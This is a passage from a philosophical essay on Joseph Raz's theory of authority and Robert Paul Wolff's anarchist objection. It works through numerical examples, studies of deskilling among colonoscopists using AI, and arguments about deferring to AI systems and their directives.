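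Another response is to require only that people of "normal capacities" could see that the authority is legitimate. Kirby asks what "normal" means. If it means average, a sound government could lose its authority because most people were mistaken about it. If it means having whatever capacities lead people to the truth, the requirement is trivial, since it could be met even if nobody in the country had those capacities. Kirby imagines that the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick was right about politics, and that John Rawls, his egalitarian rival, studied the question carefully and remained unconvinced. One could insist that Rawls was able to see the truth "in principle", because he would have seen it if he had started from other beliefs. Kirby replies that in this sense even his dog was able to see it, because it would have done so if it had been a libertarian philosopher.

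Finally, Raz might say that a government has authority only over those who accept it, but may use force against the rest when it has good reason to. Kirby finds one passage in *The Morality of Freedom* that supports this reading. On this view, a state could restrain an extremist but could not punish him for breaking the law, because the law never bound him. It could punish for disobedience only those who accepted the law and broke it anyway.

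Kirby concludes that Raz has to choose whether an authority binds only subjects who believe in it. If it does, obeying it is consistent with acting on their own judgement, but a government has no authority over those who disagree. If subjects need not believe in it, the government keeps its authority, but Raz has to give up the claim that obedience preserves self-reliance. Kirby suggests that Raz could defend the second option by appealing to the purpose of judgement. If that purpose is to conform to reason, perhaps Ben should not escape a duty just because he judged wrongly.

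Raz can concede this and still answer Wolff, who claimed that no authority is compatible with autonomy. One counterexample is enough to refute that claim, and Ruth could be one. But Raz cannot assure Ben, as he could Ruth, that he is relying on himself when he takes the tablets. He might tell Ben that he has a duty to take them, and even that he will be glad of it later.

### What the independence condition protects

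Raz's independence condition excludes authority over decisions where deciding for oneself matters more than deciding correctly. *The Limits of Razian Authority* (2012) uses this condition to defend Raz against critics who say his theory sets no real limits on what an authority may do, though it adds that he set those limits "reluctantly and equivocally".

The choice of a husband is the clearest example. Suppose Ruth's aunts, who are good at predicting which marriages will last, choose Daniel for her. They may well be right that the two would get on. But part of what people value in a marriage is that each of them chose the other, and the aunts cannot supply that by choosing well. Ruth's choice also changes what she has reason to do. Kirby explains that, for Raz, people partly create their own moral world through their projects, commitments and relationships. If Ruth commits herself to Daniel,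 for example, she gains new reasons to put up with his mother. So before she chooses, the aunts may have no complete answer to discover about whom she should marry.

Children need to make decisions for a different reason. Tom gives his ten-year-old daughter £5 a week, and she spends it on stickers and then has nothing left for her friend's birthday. Tom would have spent the money better. But at twenty she will have to manage a wage, and she can't learn to do that by watching him. Deciding for herself is valuable here mostly because it will help her make better decisions later. This reason for letting her decide will no longer apply once she has learned, whereas Ruth's reason for choosing her own husband remains however much practice she has had at making decisions.

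Raz thought that adults also need practice at making decisions. In his 2006 article he warned against leaving too many decisions to "agents, automata, or superiors", because people who do so may be unable to rely on themselves when they have to. The warning extends beyond authority, since a person can also lose the habit of deciding by relying on an agent, who acts on their behalf, or an automaton, which gives no orders.

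None of this would satisfy Wolff. Kirby points out that the independence condition protects personal autonomy, which other considerations can outweigh, rather than the kind of autonomy in Raz's 1979 principle. The condition may deny the army authority over Ruth's marriage, but Wolff would also object to her obeying an order about breakfast.

### Whether the condition says anything

The independence condition may seem merely to restate the problem. The question was when someone may give up deciding for herself, and the answer seems to be that she may when deciding for herself is less important. This is no more helpful than telling a patient to have an operation when it would do more good than harm.

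The condition rules out, for example, the aunts' authority over Ruth's marriage. It also makes the question about particular matters rather than the person's whole life. But it leaves open how much weight deciding for oneself should have, so two people who both accept it could disagree completely about whether a state may forbid smoking. They would need a further account of why choosing matters, such as the ones about marriage and pocket money.

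A second difficulty is that the condition compares things that may not be comparable. Suppose a careers service offers to choose Ruth's profession. Of the people it places, 80 per cent later value their work, compared with 60 per cent of those who choose for themselves. Ruth may be unable to say whether the better odds matter more than choosing her own career. If the two mattered equally, a service with a record of 81 per cent would tip the balance, but Ruth would probably be as unsure as before. Philosophers call such values incommensurable, meaning that neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. Raz himself argued in *The Morality of Freedom* that many valuable options are incommensurable.

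Raz can accept this and keep the condition, because it requires conforming to reason to be *more* important than deciding for oneself. If neither is more important, the condition does not hold, so the careers service has no authority over Ruth and she is free to decide for herself. But this might happen a lot. A rule that makes climbers carry radios saves some lives and takes away a choice that some climbers care about deeply. If nobody can compare the importance of the two, the rule does not bind those climbers, even though it may be a good one.

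### Many reasonable delegations

Even if every comparison is easy, Ruth could go wrong by making them one at a time. The officer knows more about drugs, a dietician knows more about food, and somebody else would be better at arranging her savings, her exercise and her evenings. It may be sensible to follow each of them, but if she follows them all, she could end up hardly directing her own life, even if she is healthy, solvent and well rested.

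An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose Ruth could follow someone else on twenty matters. Each time she does, she gains 2 points from better decisions and loses 1 point because she isn't deciding. Suppose also that directing her own life requires her to decide at least eight of the twenty herself, and that she loses a further 30 points if she decides fewer.

| Matters on which Ruth follows others | Gain from better decisions | Loss from not deciding each one | Loss of a self-directed life | Total |
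|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| 12 | 24 | 12 | 0 | +12 |
| 13 | 26 | 13 | 30 | −17 |
| 19 | 38 | 19 | 30 | −11 |
| 20 | 40 | 20 | 30 | −10 |

If Ruth considers each matter as though she were still deciding all the others, handing it over will seem to gain her a point every time, so she will hand over all twenty. She then ends up 10 points worse off than if she had handed over none.

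Raz could answer that she should consider each matter given what she has already handed over. The thirteenth would then fail the independence condition, since handing it over loses her 31 points and gains her 2. But which matter comes thirteenth depends on the order in which she hands them over. If she started with the officer and finished with the dietician, the officer has authority over her and the dietician does not, though it could have been the other way round had she started with the dietician. This is odd in a theory that makes authority depend on who would help her conform to reason.

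Real lives rarely have such a sharp threshold. Each decision that Ruth hands over probably makes her life very slightly less her own, but no single one makes a noticeable difference. If so, no single delegation will fail the test. She would have to ask from time to time whether she still directs enough of her life as a whole, and take some decisions back if she doesn't. Raz's warning about leaving "too many" decisions to others suggests that he saw the danger, but his piecemeal approach, in which authority is assessed one matter at a time, has no obvious place for a limit on the total.

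Ruth has more control if she can leave the arrangement and chooses to stay than if she is stuck in it. But the right to leave only lets her decide whether the officer goes on deciding for her, so Wolff could object that she still has no say in what the officer decides.

People can't withdraw from an authority as easily as they can stop taking advice. If the officer meets Raz's conditions, Ruth has a duty to obey until one of those conditions stops holding, even if she is tired of obeying. Withdrawing gradually would also make her worse off at first. In the table, if Ruth has handed over all twenty matters and takes back one, she goes from −10 to −11. Taking back another makes things worse again, and she sees no benefit until she has taken back eight. Someone who tried out independence one decision at a time would therefore probably conclude that it was wrong for her.

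Ruth must also be able to decide for herself once she has withdrawn. On her own she would get 70 of her hundred health decisions right, so an officer who got only 60 right would have no authority over her. Suppose that after some years of following orders she would get only 50 right by herself. The same officer would then meet the normal justification condition without having improved. If obedience weakens judgement, an authority can become legitimate by making its subjects worse at deciding for themselves.

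### Evidence on loss of skill

Whether reliance weakens judgement is partly an empirical question, and doctors have begun to study it. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) asked how doctors who regularly used such a system performed without it.

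The researchers studied four Polish centres that introduced the AI at the end of 2021 as part of a trial in which it was on or off depending on the date. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and after its introduction. They left out each centre's first hundred while the doctors got used to it. The 19 doctors had all done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years of experience on average. Before the AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of examinations (226 of 795). Afterwards, they found one in 22.4 per cent (145 of 648). The drop of 6 percentage points had a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, and it remained significant when the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

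After the AI was introduced, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations when it was on and 22.4 per cent when it was off. The earlier rate was 28.4 per cent, so they did not clearly do better with the AI than they had before it was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier randomised trials may have overstated the benefits of AI because they compared doctors using it with doctors whom it had already made less attentive. If they are right, a comparison between following a device and deciding for oneself can be misleading once people have been using the device for a while.

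The drop has several other possible explanations. The number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, mainly because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, said that the heavier workload might have tired the doctors. He also doubted that people with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might only have changed their habits. Detection rates fell furthest at the centres where they had started highest, which could be partly because chance had raised those starting rates. The average number of advanced adenomas found, which are the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

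A later trial found no loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of examinations before, 26.7 per cent during and 27.2 per cent after. Inexperienced doctors improved from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with the AI, then fell to 36.3 per cent without it, which was not significantly different from their starting rate once the researchers allowed for differences between patients.

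The two studies may be compatible, since the Polish doctors were still using the AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once the AI is gone. Their results are not conclusive, because some of the inexperienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase, and the study lasted long enough for them to have improved with practice anyway. The same problem affects a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI did not decline. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on that study, called its result reassuring. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study.

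So the evidence that reliance weakens skill is thin, and it concerns spotting growths on a screen rather than working out what one ought to do. The doctors were also free to ignore the AI's marks, so if they lost skill, it was by relying on a device they had no duty to obey. That fits Raz's warning, which covered automata as well as superiors, but it doesn't show that obeying orders has the same effect.

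In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that doctors who search less hard for growths may be attending to something more useful, such as whether they have examined the whole bowel. They thought this would be dangerous only if hospitals did not preserve the skills doctors need when the AI fails or misleads them. They recommended regular periods of work or simulation with the AI switched off. In reply, Budzyń and two of his colleagues described their study as hypothesis-generating and called for rigorous trials.

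Ruth could use this kind of practice too. If she decided ten of her hundred health questions herself, she would expect to get seven right instead of nine, and two more mistakes might be worth it to stay able to judge the officer. But a soldier can't ignore orders for a day the way a doctor can turn off an AI. Ruth can instead write down what she would have chosen before she reads each order, follow the order, and see later who was right. Raz's theory allows this, because pre-emption restricts only what she acts on. It would help her notice if the officer got worse, though she might learn less from choices whose consequences she never faces.

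## Whether a directive should replace one's own reasons or be weighed with them

If Ruth writes down her own choice before reading each order, she will find that she and the medical officer sometimes disagree. Raz thinks the order then replaces her opposing reasons. She could instead treat the order as strong evidence about which choice is best and weigh it with everything else she knows. She would still benefit from the officer's better judgement, but she would make each decision herself. If this worked as well as obedience, it would remove much of the conflict between authority and autonomy.

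### When Ruth and the officer disagree

Ruth gets 70 of her hundred health decisions right by herself, and the officer gets 90 right. Suppose each decision is a choice between two options, such as taking a tablet or not taking it. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so that Ruth is no more likely to go wrong where the officer does than anywhere else. On average, the decisions then divide as follows:

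| | Officer right | Officer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth right | 63 | 7 | 70 |
| Ruth wrong | 27 | 3 | 30 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They disagree about 34 decisions, and the officer is right about 27 of these, or 79 per cent. If Ruth tossed a coin at each disagreement and overrode the officer on heads, she would on average correct 3.5 of the officer's mistakes and make 13.5 new ones, so her total of correct decisions would fall from 90 to 80.

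Raz relied on a similar comparison in *The Morality of Freedom*. In a passage that Quigley (2023) quotes in *Against Deference to Authority*, he considered treating an authority's reasons as "20 percent stronger" than they seemed to him. Sometimes the extra weight would lead him to agree with the authority, and he would then make as few mistakes as it does. When it did not, he would make as many as before. Raz concluded that he would do better to follow the authority every time.

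This is a good argument against giving the officer too little weight, but it doesn't show that weighing is a mistake. If Ruth knows only how often each of them is right, the correct way to weigh their opinions is to side with the officer in all 34 disagreements, because the officer is nearly four times as likely to be right. She would then act exactly as she would if the orders replaced her own reasons. To do better, she would have to be more reliable on some decisions than on others and be able to tell which.

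### Decisions on which Ruth knows better

Quigley thinks people are often in this position. He describes a government that responds to a pandemic by dividing the country into districts and forbidding travel between them. A woman lives beside a boundary, and a sick relative a few streets away on the other side can't get proper care. She is no expert on epidemics, and she accepts that the policy is reasonable. But she knows that the boundary had to go somewhere, and that the officials who drew it were not thinking about her relative. Quigley thinks she should cross the boundary.

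He calls this kind of knowledge "accidental expertise". In another of his examples, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) advised in early 2020 that masks were useful only for medical staff and people who had, or strongly suspected they had, COVID-19. Zeynep Tufekci, an academic with no medical credentials, pointed out in the *New York Times* that this made little sense, since medical staff wore masks whether or not they were infected. Readers could follow her argument without being able to do the CDC's work.

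Suppose ten of Ruth's hundred decisions depend on something she knows and the officer does not, such as how she reacted to a certain drug as a child. She is right about these 99 per cent of the time. Since she still gets 70 right overall, she must be right about only 67 per cent of the other ninety. The officer is right 90 per cent of the time in both groups. If Ruth acts on her own view in exactly those ten cases and follows the officer in the rest, she will get 90.9 right on average. This is the best possible policy, but it gains her less than one decision in a hundred over always following the officer.

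Even this gain depends on her recognising the ten special decisions. Her chance of being right rises from 90 to 99 per cent each time she recognises one, but falls from 90 to 67 per cent each time she mistakes an ordinary decision for a special one, so one such mistake outweighs the gain from recognising two special decisions. She gains overall only if more than about 72 per cent of the decisions she takes to be special really are. If she picked out all ten but also included ten ordinary ones, she would get 88.6 right, fewer than if she had never trusted herself.

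Ruth's disagreement with the officer is a poor sign that a decision is special. Only about one of the 34 disagreements concerns the ten special decisions, and Ruth is wrong in more than four-fifths of the others. She needs other evidence that a decision is special, such as knowing a relevant fact that is missing from her medical file. So the example supports Raz's view that people should distrust their own opinion of an order's merits. It counts against replacement only for people who know the limits of their judgement fairly well.

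Raz could say that the officer has no authority over the ten special decisions, as she had none over Ruth's sprains. But Ruth could recognise a sprain before reading the officer's order. Quigley objects that accidental expertise does not fall into fields that people can mark off in advance. Ruth would have to examine an order's merits to find out whether it bound her, and a binding order was supposed to make that unnecessary.

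Raz's possible exemption for clear mistakes does not solve the problem, because many mistakes can be detected but are not obvious. Quigley calls orders that seem to contain such mistakes "suspicious". He imagines a bomber pilot near the end of the Second World War whose superiors order him to help destroy a city with a nuclear weapon. They argue that the bombing will end the war sooner and save lives overall. The pilot can't immediately dismiss this argument, and he knows less about the war than they do. Quigley still thinks he should deliberate about whether to take part.

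A defender of replacement might worry that people will find an order suspicious whenever they dislike it. Quigley replies that people this biased would also misjudge which subjects they are experts on, and Raz's theory already relies on them to judge that. The reply is fair, but it doesn't show that people would pass a test like Ruth's 72 per cent. A pharmacologist has a degree and years of results to support her belief that she knows about drugs, while someone who thinks she has spotted a single bad order may have much less evidence that she is right.

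### How much weight to give an order

*Second-Order Reasons, Uncertainty and Legal Theory* (Perry, 1989) suggests that there are more possibilities than ordinary weighing and complete replacement. Perry interprets Raz's account of authority as a strategy for people who are uncertain what they ought to do. If James promises to help Tom move house, the promise changes what James ought to do. An officer's order that Ruth take a certain drug usually doesn't change which drug is best for her, but it does change how she should choose.

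If following orders is a strategy, Ruth could adopt a less extreme version of it. Perry introduced "reweighting reasons", which are reasons to give another reason more or less weight than it seems to have. Ruth might give her dislike of pills half its apparent weight because she knows she exaggerates it. An exclusionary reason is the special case in which the weight falls to zero. Perry thought this idea might explain the presumption of innocence, under which a court acquits a defendant whom the evidence shows to be only probably guilty. But he provisionally accepted Raz's claim that partial weighting has no place when someone defers to an authority simply because it is the better judge.

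Perry was more confident about another limit on deference, an "epistemic threshold" for how sure a person has to be that an authority is mistaken before she stops deferring to it. Thresholds can range from deferring only when she has no opinion of her own to deferring however certain she is. He argued that the best threshold could vary between people, situations and authorities, and might be fairly low for an authority that was only moderately better than its subject and somewhat erratic. He thought courts were already moving towards such thresholds in deciding when to overrule specialist tribunals.

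Quigley suggests that a person might disobey only if she is more than 75 per cent confident, though he thinks the right figure depends on the stakes and on how well she knows herself. It also depends on what she has already taken into account. If Ruth is 75 per cent confident before she considers the officer's opinion, she should still follow the officer, who is right 90 per cent of the time, because when they disagree she has only a 25 per cent chance of being right. If she is 75 per cent confident after allowing for the officer's opinion and record, she has already weighed the order and would do better to act on her own view. The only reason for a threshold above 50 per cent would then be to protect her from overconfidence.

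### Doubts about exclusionary reasons

Raz holds that a binding directive replaces people's own reasons by giving them an exclusionary reason, which is a reason not to act on certain other reasons. Himma (2024) argues in *The Practical Otiosity of Exclusionary Reasons* that nobody needs such reasons to decide what to do. In Raz's example, Ann turns down an investment because she is too tired to assess it. Himma points out that Ann can also choose whether to assess the investment, and that her tiredness is an ordinary reason not to do so that night. Similarly, a soldier ordered to seize a van can treat the order as a very weighty reason, which he should disregard only to prevent something like a gross injustice. Himma concludes that Raz's examples show that people can use exclusionary reasons without contradicting themselves, but not that they ever need to use them.

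Weight alone cannot easily explain why an order defeats some reasons and not others. If the order to report to the clinic at eight were weighty enough to defeat even an intense wish to stay in bed, it might also outweigh a stranger's need for help on the way. Raz avoids this problem because he holds that the order excludes the wish but not the need. Himma could answer that wanting to stay in bed is never a strong reason. That seems right, but orders are also supposed to settle disputes in which both sides have strong reasons.

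Raz held that an exclusionary reason excludes being motivated by certain considerations. Moore (2023), in *Requiem for a Concept*, objects that commanders don't usually care about motives. If Ruth takes the tablets, she has done what the officer ordered, whatever her motive. Raz could largely agree, because he thinks an order excludes only reasons for disobeying it, and Ruth has not acted on those reasons if she takes the tablets.

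An order might instead make the excluded considerations irrelevant to what is right. Moore thinks many people believe this about orders and promises, but that they are wrong because the tablets will upset Ruth's stomach just as badly after the order as before. Finally, an order might give her a reason to stop thinking about the question. Moore accepts that expert advice can do this. A forecast of rain doesn't make it any worse to get wet at a picnic, but it gives people a reason to believe they will get wet, and they may then sensibly stop debating whether to go. But he denies that commands create exclusionary reasons in any of these three ways.

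Moore's most damaging point is that a person can double count the crack in Tom's wall only if she is adding up reasons to find out what Tom ought to pay. So if Raz wants to use double counting to defend pre-emption, he seems to need the view that the ruling stops the crack from counting towards what is right, which he had always rejected. Moore reports that in an unpublished manuscript of 2021, Raz decided to "remain non-committal" on whether exclusionary reasons were the best explanation of pre-emption. This leaves room for a simpler defence of replacement. Ruth should let the officer's orders settle the matter because she will make fewer mistakes that way, whether or not the orders give her a special kind of reason.

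Himma also summarises objections by Daniel Whiting and Gur. Whiting rejects reasons about reasons altogether, because he thinks people cannot choose which reasons to act on. Ruth can't choose her motives at will, but an examiner who recognises a neighbour's handwriting can try to stop it from affecting the mark, and can ask a colleague to mark the paper if that fails. Gur accepts that exclusionary reasons make sense but thinks it is unreasonable to exclude valid reasons completely. The ten special decisions give his objection some support. If the officer was supposed to consider Ruth's medical history but missed her childhood reaction, complete exclusion would stop Ruth from acting on the fact that makes her the better judge.

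### Obeying from habit

Quigley thinks people should obey reasonably just laws out of habit rather than weigh every law they encounter, which they couldn't do anyway. He uses "habit" to mean an automatic way of acting that people can train and that unusual circumstances can interrupt. For example, a commuter drives her usual route to work without thinking about it or checking for roadworks every morning, but she takes another route if she hears that there are some. Once something has interrupted a habit, the person can consider all the relevant reasons, with none excluded. If she then finds that she doesn't know enough to decide, she can still defer.

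Ruth would normally take whatever the officer prescribed without thinking about it. If she saw the name of the drug that once made her ill, she would stop and think. On Raz's theory, she may also think about the drug, but she may act on her conclusion only if the mistake is clear or falls outside what the officer was supposed to consider.

Quigley finds this separation of thought from action bizarre. He imagines a rule against considering whether to leave work early, which he follows because considering it every day would take too much effort. Over lunch he discusses the rule with someone, uses that day as an example, and realises it would be an excellent day to leave. If the rule excludes acting on this conclusion, he has to stay at work to avoid the effort of thinking about a question he has already answered.

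That objection is convincing against excluding reasons merely to save effort, but less so when the person's judgement is unreliable. If Ann assessed the investment for amusement and decided it was excellent, she would still be tired and have grounds to distrust her conclusion. Likewise, when Ruth idly concludes that the officer is wrong, the officer is usually right.

People can also have a reason to follow a poor directive, since every exception may weaken a useful habit. Quigley thinks this partly explains why people should sometimes comply with the law whatever it requires. But the reason is limited and depends on how easily a person's habits break.

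Quigley does not mind whether people call this obedience. He allows that it may be a form of scepticism about authority, since it explains why the law is useful rather than why anyone has a right to command. Wolff would probably dislike that a habitual subject deliberates less than Raz's subject on ordinary days, because she complies before she has considered anything, but approve of her keeping the final say whenever she does stop to think. The policy also depends on the right things prompting her to reconsider. If Ruth stopped to reconsider every unpleasant drug and trusted her conclusions, she would soon make more mistakes than if she had obeyed.

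### Orders that change the right answer

The figures for Ruth and the officer depend on each decision having a right answer before the officer gives an order. Decisions about how to coordinate people don't have one. If the officer has told everyone to come to the clinic at eight, Ruth should come at eight, however sure she is that nine would suit the unit better.

The figures also treat each decision separately. Suppose ten lorry drivers must take the same road through dangerous country so that they can help one another if a lorry breaks down. If each driver independently follows the planned route nine days in ten and otherwise takes a road he thinks better, all ten will be on the planned route on only about 35 per cent of days. Even if every driver were right about the condition of the road he chose, the convoy would usually be incomplete. Special knowledge that justifies an exception when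 someone acts alone may not justify it when others are counting on her.

Someone who weighs reasons can take this into account by giving weight to what other people will do. Quigley thinks estimates of other people's behaviour, together with a general habit of obeying the law, are enough for coordination. He also argues that coordination alone can't explain authority, because a tyrant can coordinate people too. Weighing what others will do works well for driving on the left, where everybody's habits are settled. It works less well on the convoy's first day, when no driver knows how readily the others will make exceptions. The drivers would be safer if they all treated the route as fixed and knew that the others did too.

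Coordination also produces some of the errors that Quigley wants people to notice. A law can coordinate people only if it is simple enough to follow, and the woman beside the district boundary knows as well as the officials do that a simple law will fit some cases badly.

### Treating an AI system's output as evidence

Philosophers have had the same argument about belief. Linda Zagzebski adapted Raz's idea and argued that an expert's belief should replace a layperson's reasons for belief. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, asks whether this applies to AI systems that are more accurate than their users, such as some that check medical scans for disease. The case for replacement is again the track record. If a system is right more often than a doctor, compromising between its conclusion and hers seems likely to make her less accurate than adopting its conclusion would.

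Lange rejects replacement because he thinks AI makes three familiar objections to it more serious:

- Experts may overlook something a layperson knows. The users of a very accurate system may assume that it has already taken everything they know into account.
- People may be unable to escape a community that has taught them to trust bad authorities. An AI system can shape what its users see, without the hesitation or incoherence that might make them doubt a human expert.
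- People who replace their own grounds with an expert's conclusion may understand less than before. A human expert can usually offer some grounds in return, but many AI systems supply only a conclusion.

Lange proposes what he calls a total evidence view, on which users treat a system's output as a contributory reason and add it to their own reasons. On this view, a user should defer by default, but she should withhold or reconsider deference if the question lies outside the field in which the system has been validated, if there are signs of bias or repeated errors, if a comparably reliable person or system gives a different answer, or if she has reasons that plausibly did not factor into the output.

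Lange claims three advantages for this view. It helps experts keep their skills, because they have to stay alert to exceptions. It gives a reason for human oversight that does not depend on moral or political values, since somebody has to notice when the system is outside its field or conflicts with another authority. It also explains why distrust can be rational, for example when a system has a poor record. He thinks few current systems would easily meet his standards for deference, though some narrow medical imaging systems come close.

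The claim about skills is plausible but unproven. A doctor who checks whether a scan is a type the system can handle is not practising how to read it, but research on whether reliance weakens skill has so far been mixed. The argument for oversight is stronger, but it depends on people being able to recognise the exceptions. On Lange's view, Ruth could reconsider whenever she had a reason that the system had plausibly missed. Many such reasons are weak, and if she acted on all of them she could easily do worse than someone who always deferred.

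Lange's view is also closer to replacement than its name suggests. When none of the exceptions applies, the user defers, and her own reasons make no difference to her conclusion. Raz might almost accept this, because he also lets people look for signs that an authority is biased or acting outside its field. They would still differ over new evidence. Raz would ask whether the authority was supposed to consider it.

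The principle of epistemic heed requires more of the user. It responds to the prospect of a superintelligence, a system far better than humans at nearly every kind of thinking. Nick Bostrom suggested in *Superintelligence* (2014) that people should defer to such a system whenever feasible, since its beliefs would probably be truer than theirs. On an Aristotelian view, however, people flourish partly by exercising their own practical judgement, so they would lose something by deferring even if the system were never wrong. The principle is meant to satisfy both views. Under it, people should reason for themselves as far as possible and also pay careful attention to the system's opinion. They should try to understand its grounds, compare its conclusion with their own and take any difference seriously.

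An obvious objection is that heeding a correct opinion does not make it more correct. Defenders of the principle reply that people sometimes walk when they could drive, because getting there quickly isn't their only aim. But walking still gets them there, while reasoning for oneself can lead to the wrong decision. If the system were perfect and Ruth got 70 of 100 decisions right, she would disagree with it on the other 30 and be wrong each time. She could reason for herself and then follow the system, which is much like what Raz allows, or she could act on her own conclusion and accept the mistakes. The principle encourages the first option and provides no way to decide how many mistakes the second would be worth.

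### From believing to acting

Lange limits his argument to AI systems that supply information and sets aside those designed to solve practical problems. There is good reason to be cautious about applying it to orders, because an objection to replacing one's reasons for belief can succeed without showing that anyone should act differently. When Ruth and the officer agree, they are right in 63 cases out of 66, or about 95 per cent of the time. When they disagree, the officer is right only 79 per cent of the time. If the officer's opinion replaced Ruth's, she would be 90 per cent confident in both situations, which is too low when they agree and too high when they disagree. Weighing the two opinions therefore gives her more accurate beliefs, even if she takes the same tablets.

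Ruth's degree of confidence does affect what she should do when one mistake would be much worse than the other. Perry gives the example of someone who expects a dry day but carries an umbrella because there is a 20 per cent chance of rain. Suppose the officer thinks a headache tablet is safe for Ruth, and Ruth thinks it will cause a severe reaction. Given their usual records, the officer is probably right, but a 21 per cent chance of a severe reaction is a good reason to put up with the headache. The officer may have considered the danger, but she could not have allowed for Ruth's disagreement if she didn't know about it. Ruth should at least tell her before taking the tablet.

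If orders were only evidence, Ruth could follow nearly all of them without giving up her moral autonomy. If she knew exactly which ten decisions were special, she would override the officer about one time in a hundred. She would look like an obedient soldier, but each time she would be acting on her own assessment of the evidence, including the officer's record. Wolff would have little reason to object, unless he insisted that she work out the medical question herself.

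But evidence does not create a duty, so if the officer's order is only evidence, Ruth may be foolish to ignore it, but she has not disobeyed anyone. Treating directives as evidence describes the specialist on the train reasonably well, but it describes the arbitrator poorly. Even if Tom had better grounds than the arbitrator for his opinion of the damage, he would still owe the builder what she ruled, because the two men agreed to accept her decision.

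## What each view implies for binding directives from an AI system

Ruth has a blood clot in her leg and needs a blood thinner, and the right dose changes from week to week. Too little may let the clot grow, and too much may make her bleed. Her hospital has an AI system that works out doses from patients' blood tests better than the doctors do. Whether Ruth could have a duty to follow the system's directives depends partly on the role the hospital gives it.

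### Advising, applying rules and giving orders

The hospital could use the system as an adviser. The system would suggest 5 milligrams, and Ruth and her doctor would decide how much weight to give the suggestion. It would then have theoretical authority at most.

Alternatively, the doctors could write a rule, such as cutting the dose by a tenth whenever a patient's blood takes too long to clot, and use the system only to apply it. If Ruth has a duty to follow the rule, it comes from the doctors' authority, not the system's.

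The hospital could also announce that patients must take, and nurses must give, whatever dose the system sets. In that case, nobody has chosen Ruth's dose or written a rule that specifies it. Only this arrangement raises the full question of whether an AI system's directive can give someone a duty to follow it.

It is not always obvious whether an AI system's output is advice or a binding directive. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court considered COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. According to Rost's preprint on government by superintelligent systems, *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026), the court allowed the program's estimates to inform sentences but not determine them. Rost thinks this distinction can last while judges can still assess cases for themselves. But a judge who adopted the program's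 estimate every time would in effect be treating it as binding, whatever the court had ruled.

A system that supposedly applies other people's rules may also shape policy. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, point out that automating a decision often brings in outside experts, who then make substantive policy choices. Lazar (2024), in *Automatic Authorities*, gives the example of the head of the company behind COMPAS, whose preference for one definition of fairness over another could affect thousands of bail decisions, even though no legislature gave him that role.

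Some automated systems control people without directing them. Lazar describes car leases under which software disables the car when the driver misses a payment. The driver has no order to obey or disobey. If the hospital's drug cabinet would not release more than 5 milligrams, the hospital would have power over Ruth's dose in Wolff's sense, but it would not be asking her to obey. So the debate between Wolff and Raz covers only part of what worries people about rule by algorithm.

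### What Wolff would allow

Applying Wolff's 1970 argument to AI systems is a reconstruction, but an easy one, because the argument does not depend on how good the person giving orders is. If Ruth must make the final decision about what she ought to do, she may not leave it to a medical officer who is right 90 times in 100, or to an AI system that is right every time.

Wolff would still let Ruth rely on the system a good deal. She can treat its output as a fact to consider, as the passenger on his sinking ship treats the captain's orders. If the system has set her dose at 5 milligrams, the pharmacist has probably checked her other medicines on that assumption, which is a reason to take 5 rather than 4. The system's good record is another reason. Wolff would object to her going along with the directive only if she did so because the hospital had said she must do as the system says.

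Wolff's concession that a patient may reasonably forfeit his autonomy to a doctor is a bigger problem for the anarchist. An AI system that chooses drug doses better than a doctor seems to have at least as strong a claim to the patient's deference. If expertise makes the forfeit reasonable, then as AI systems become expert in more subjects, it will become reasonable to forfeit autonomy in more of life. An anarchist who wants to resist this conclusion has to withdraw the concession.

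Wolff's one exception, the community that makes its laws unanimously, could include AI systems in a limited way. If an AI system drafts a budget and every citizen reads it and votes for it, the citizens have enacted it themselves, and Wolff would not care who or what drafted it. But if they voted unanimously to accept every future budget the system produced, that promise would be a wild card in Reiman's sense.

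### Raz on doses, careers and budgets

Raz's theory raises the same questions about an AI system as about a medical officer, and the answers differ from one subject to another. Rost, who applies the theory to superintelligent systems, thinks it offers the most promising route to legitimate AI authority because it does not require people to understand an authority's reasoning.

**Drug doses.** Suppose Ruth would keep her blood in the safe range on 50 days out of 100 by choosing her own doses, and on 75 by following the system. If the system's mistakes are no worse than hers, she conforms better to her reasons by following it. The independence condition also holds, as it did for the safety of medicines. If Ruth can also find all this out, the system seems to have authority over her dose.

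But Raz's reply to Darwall about the financial expert implies that the system is only Ruth's adviser, because once it has told her the best dose, she gains nothing by treating that advice as an order.

The nurses are in a different position. If the morning nurse thinks 5 milligrams is too much and gives Ruth 4, the evening nurse may assume Ruth had 5 and misread the next blood test. The ward works better if everyone treats the dose on the chart as settled, even someone who could have chosen a better one. Raz's reply allowed for directives that coordinate people in this way. On his later view, the system can therefore bind the people who give the drug more easily than the patient who takes it.

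Greater accuracy makes little difference in the choice of a career. Even if an AI system could predict with 95 per cent accuracy which jobs people would come to value, most people would think it more important to choose their own work. As with Ruth's choice of a husband, there may also be no complete answer for the system to find before the person commits to a career.

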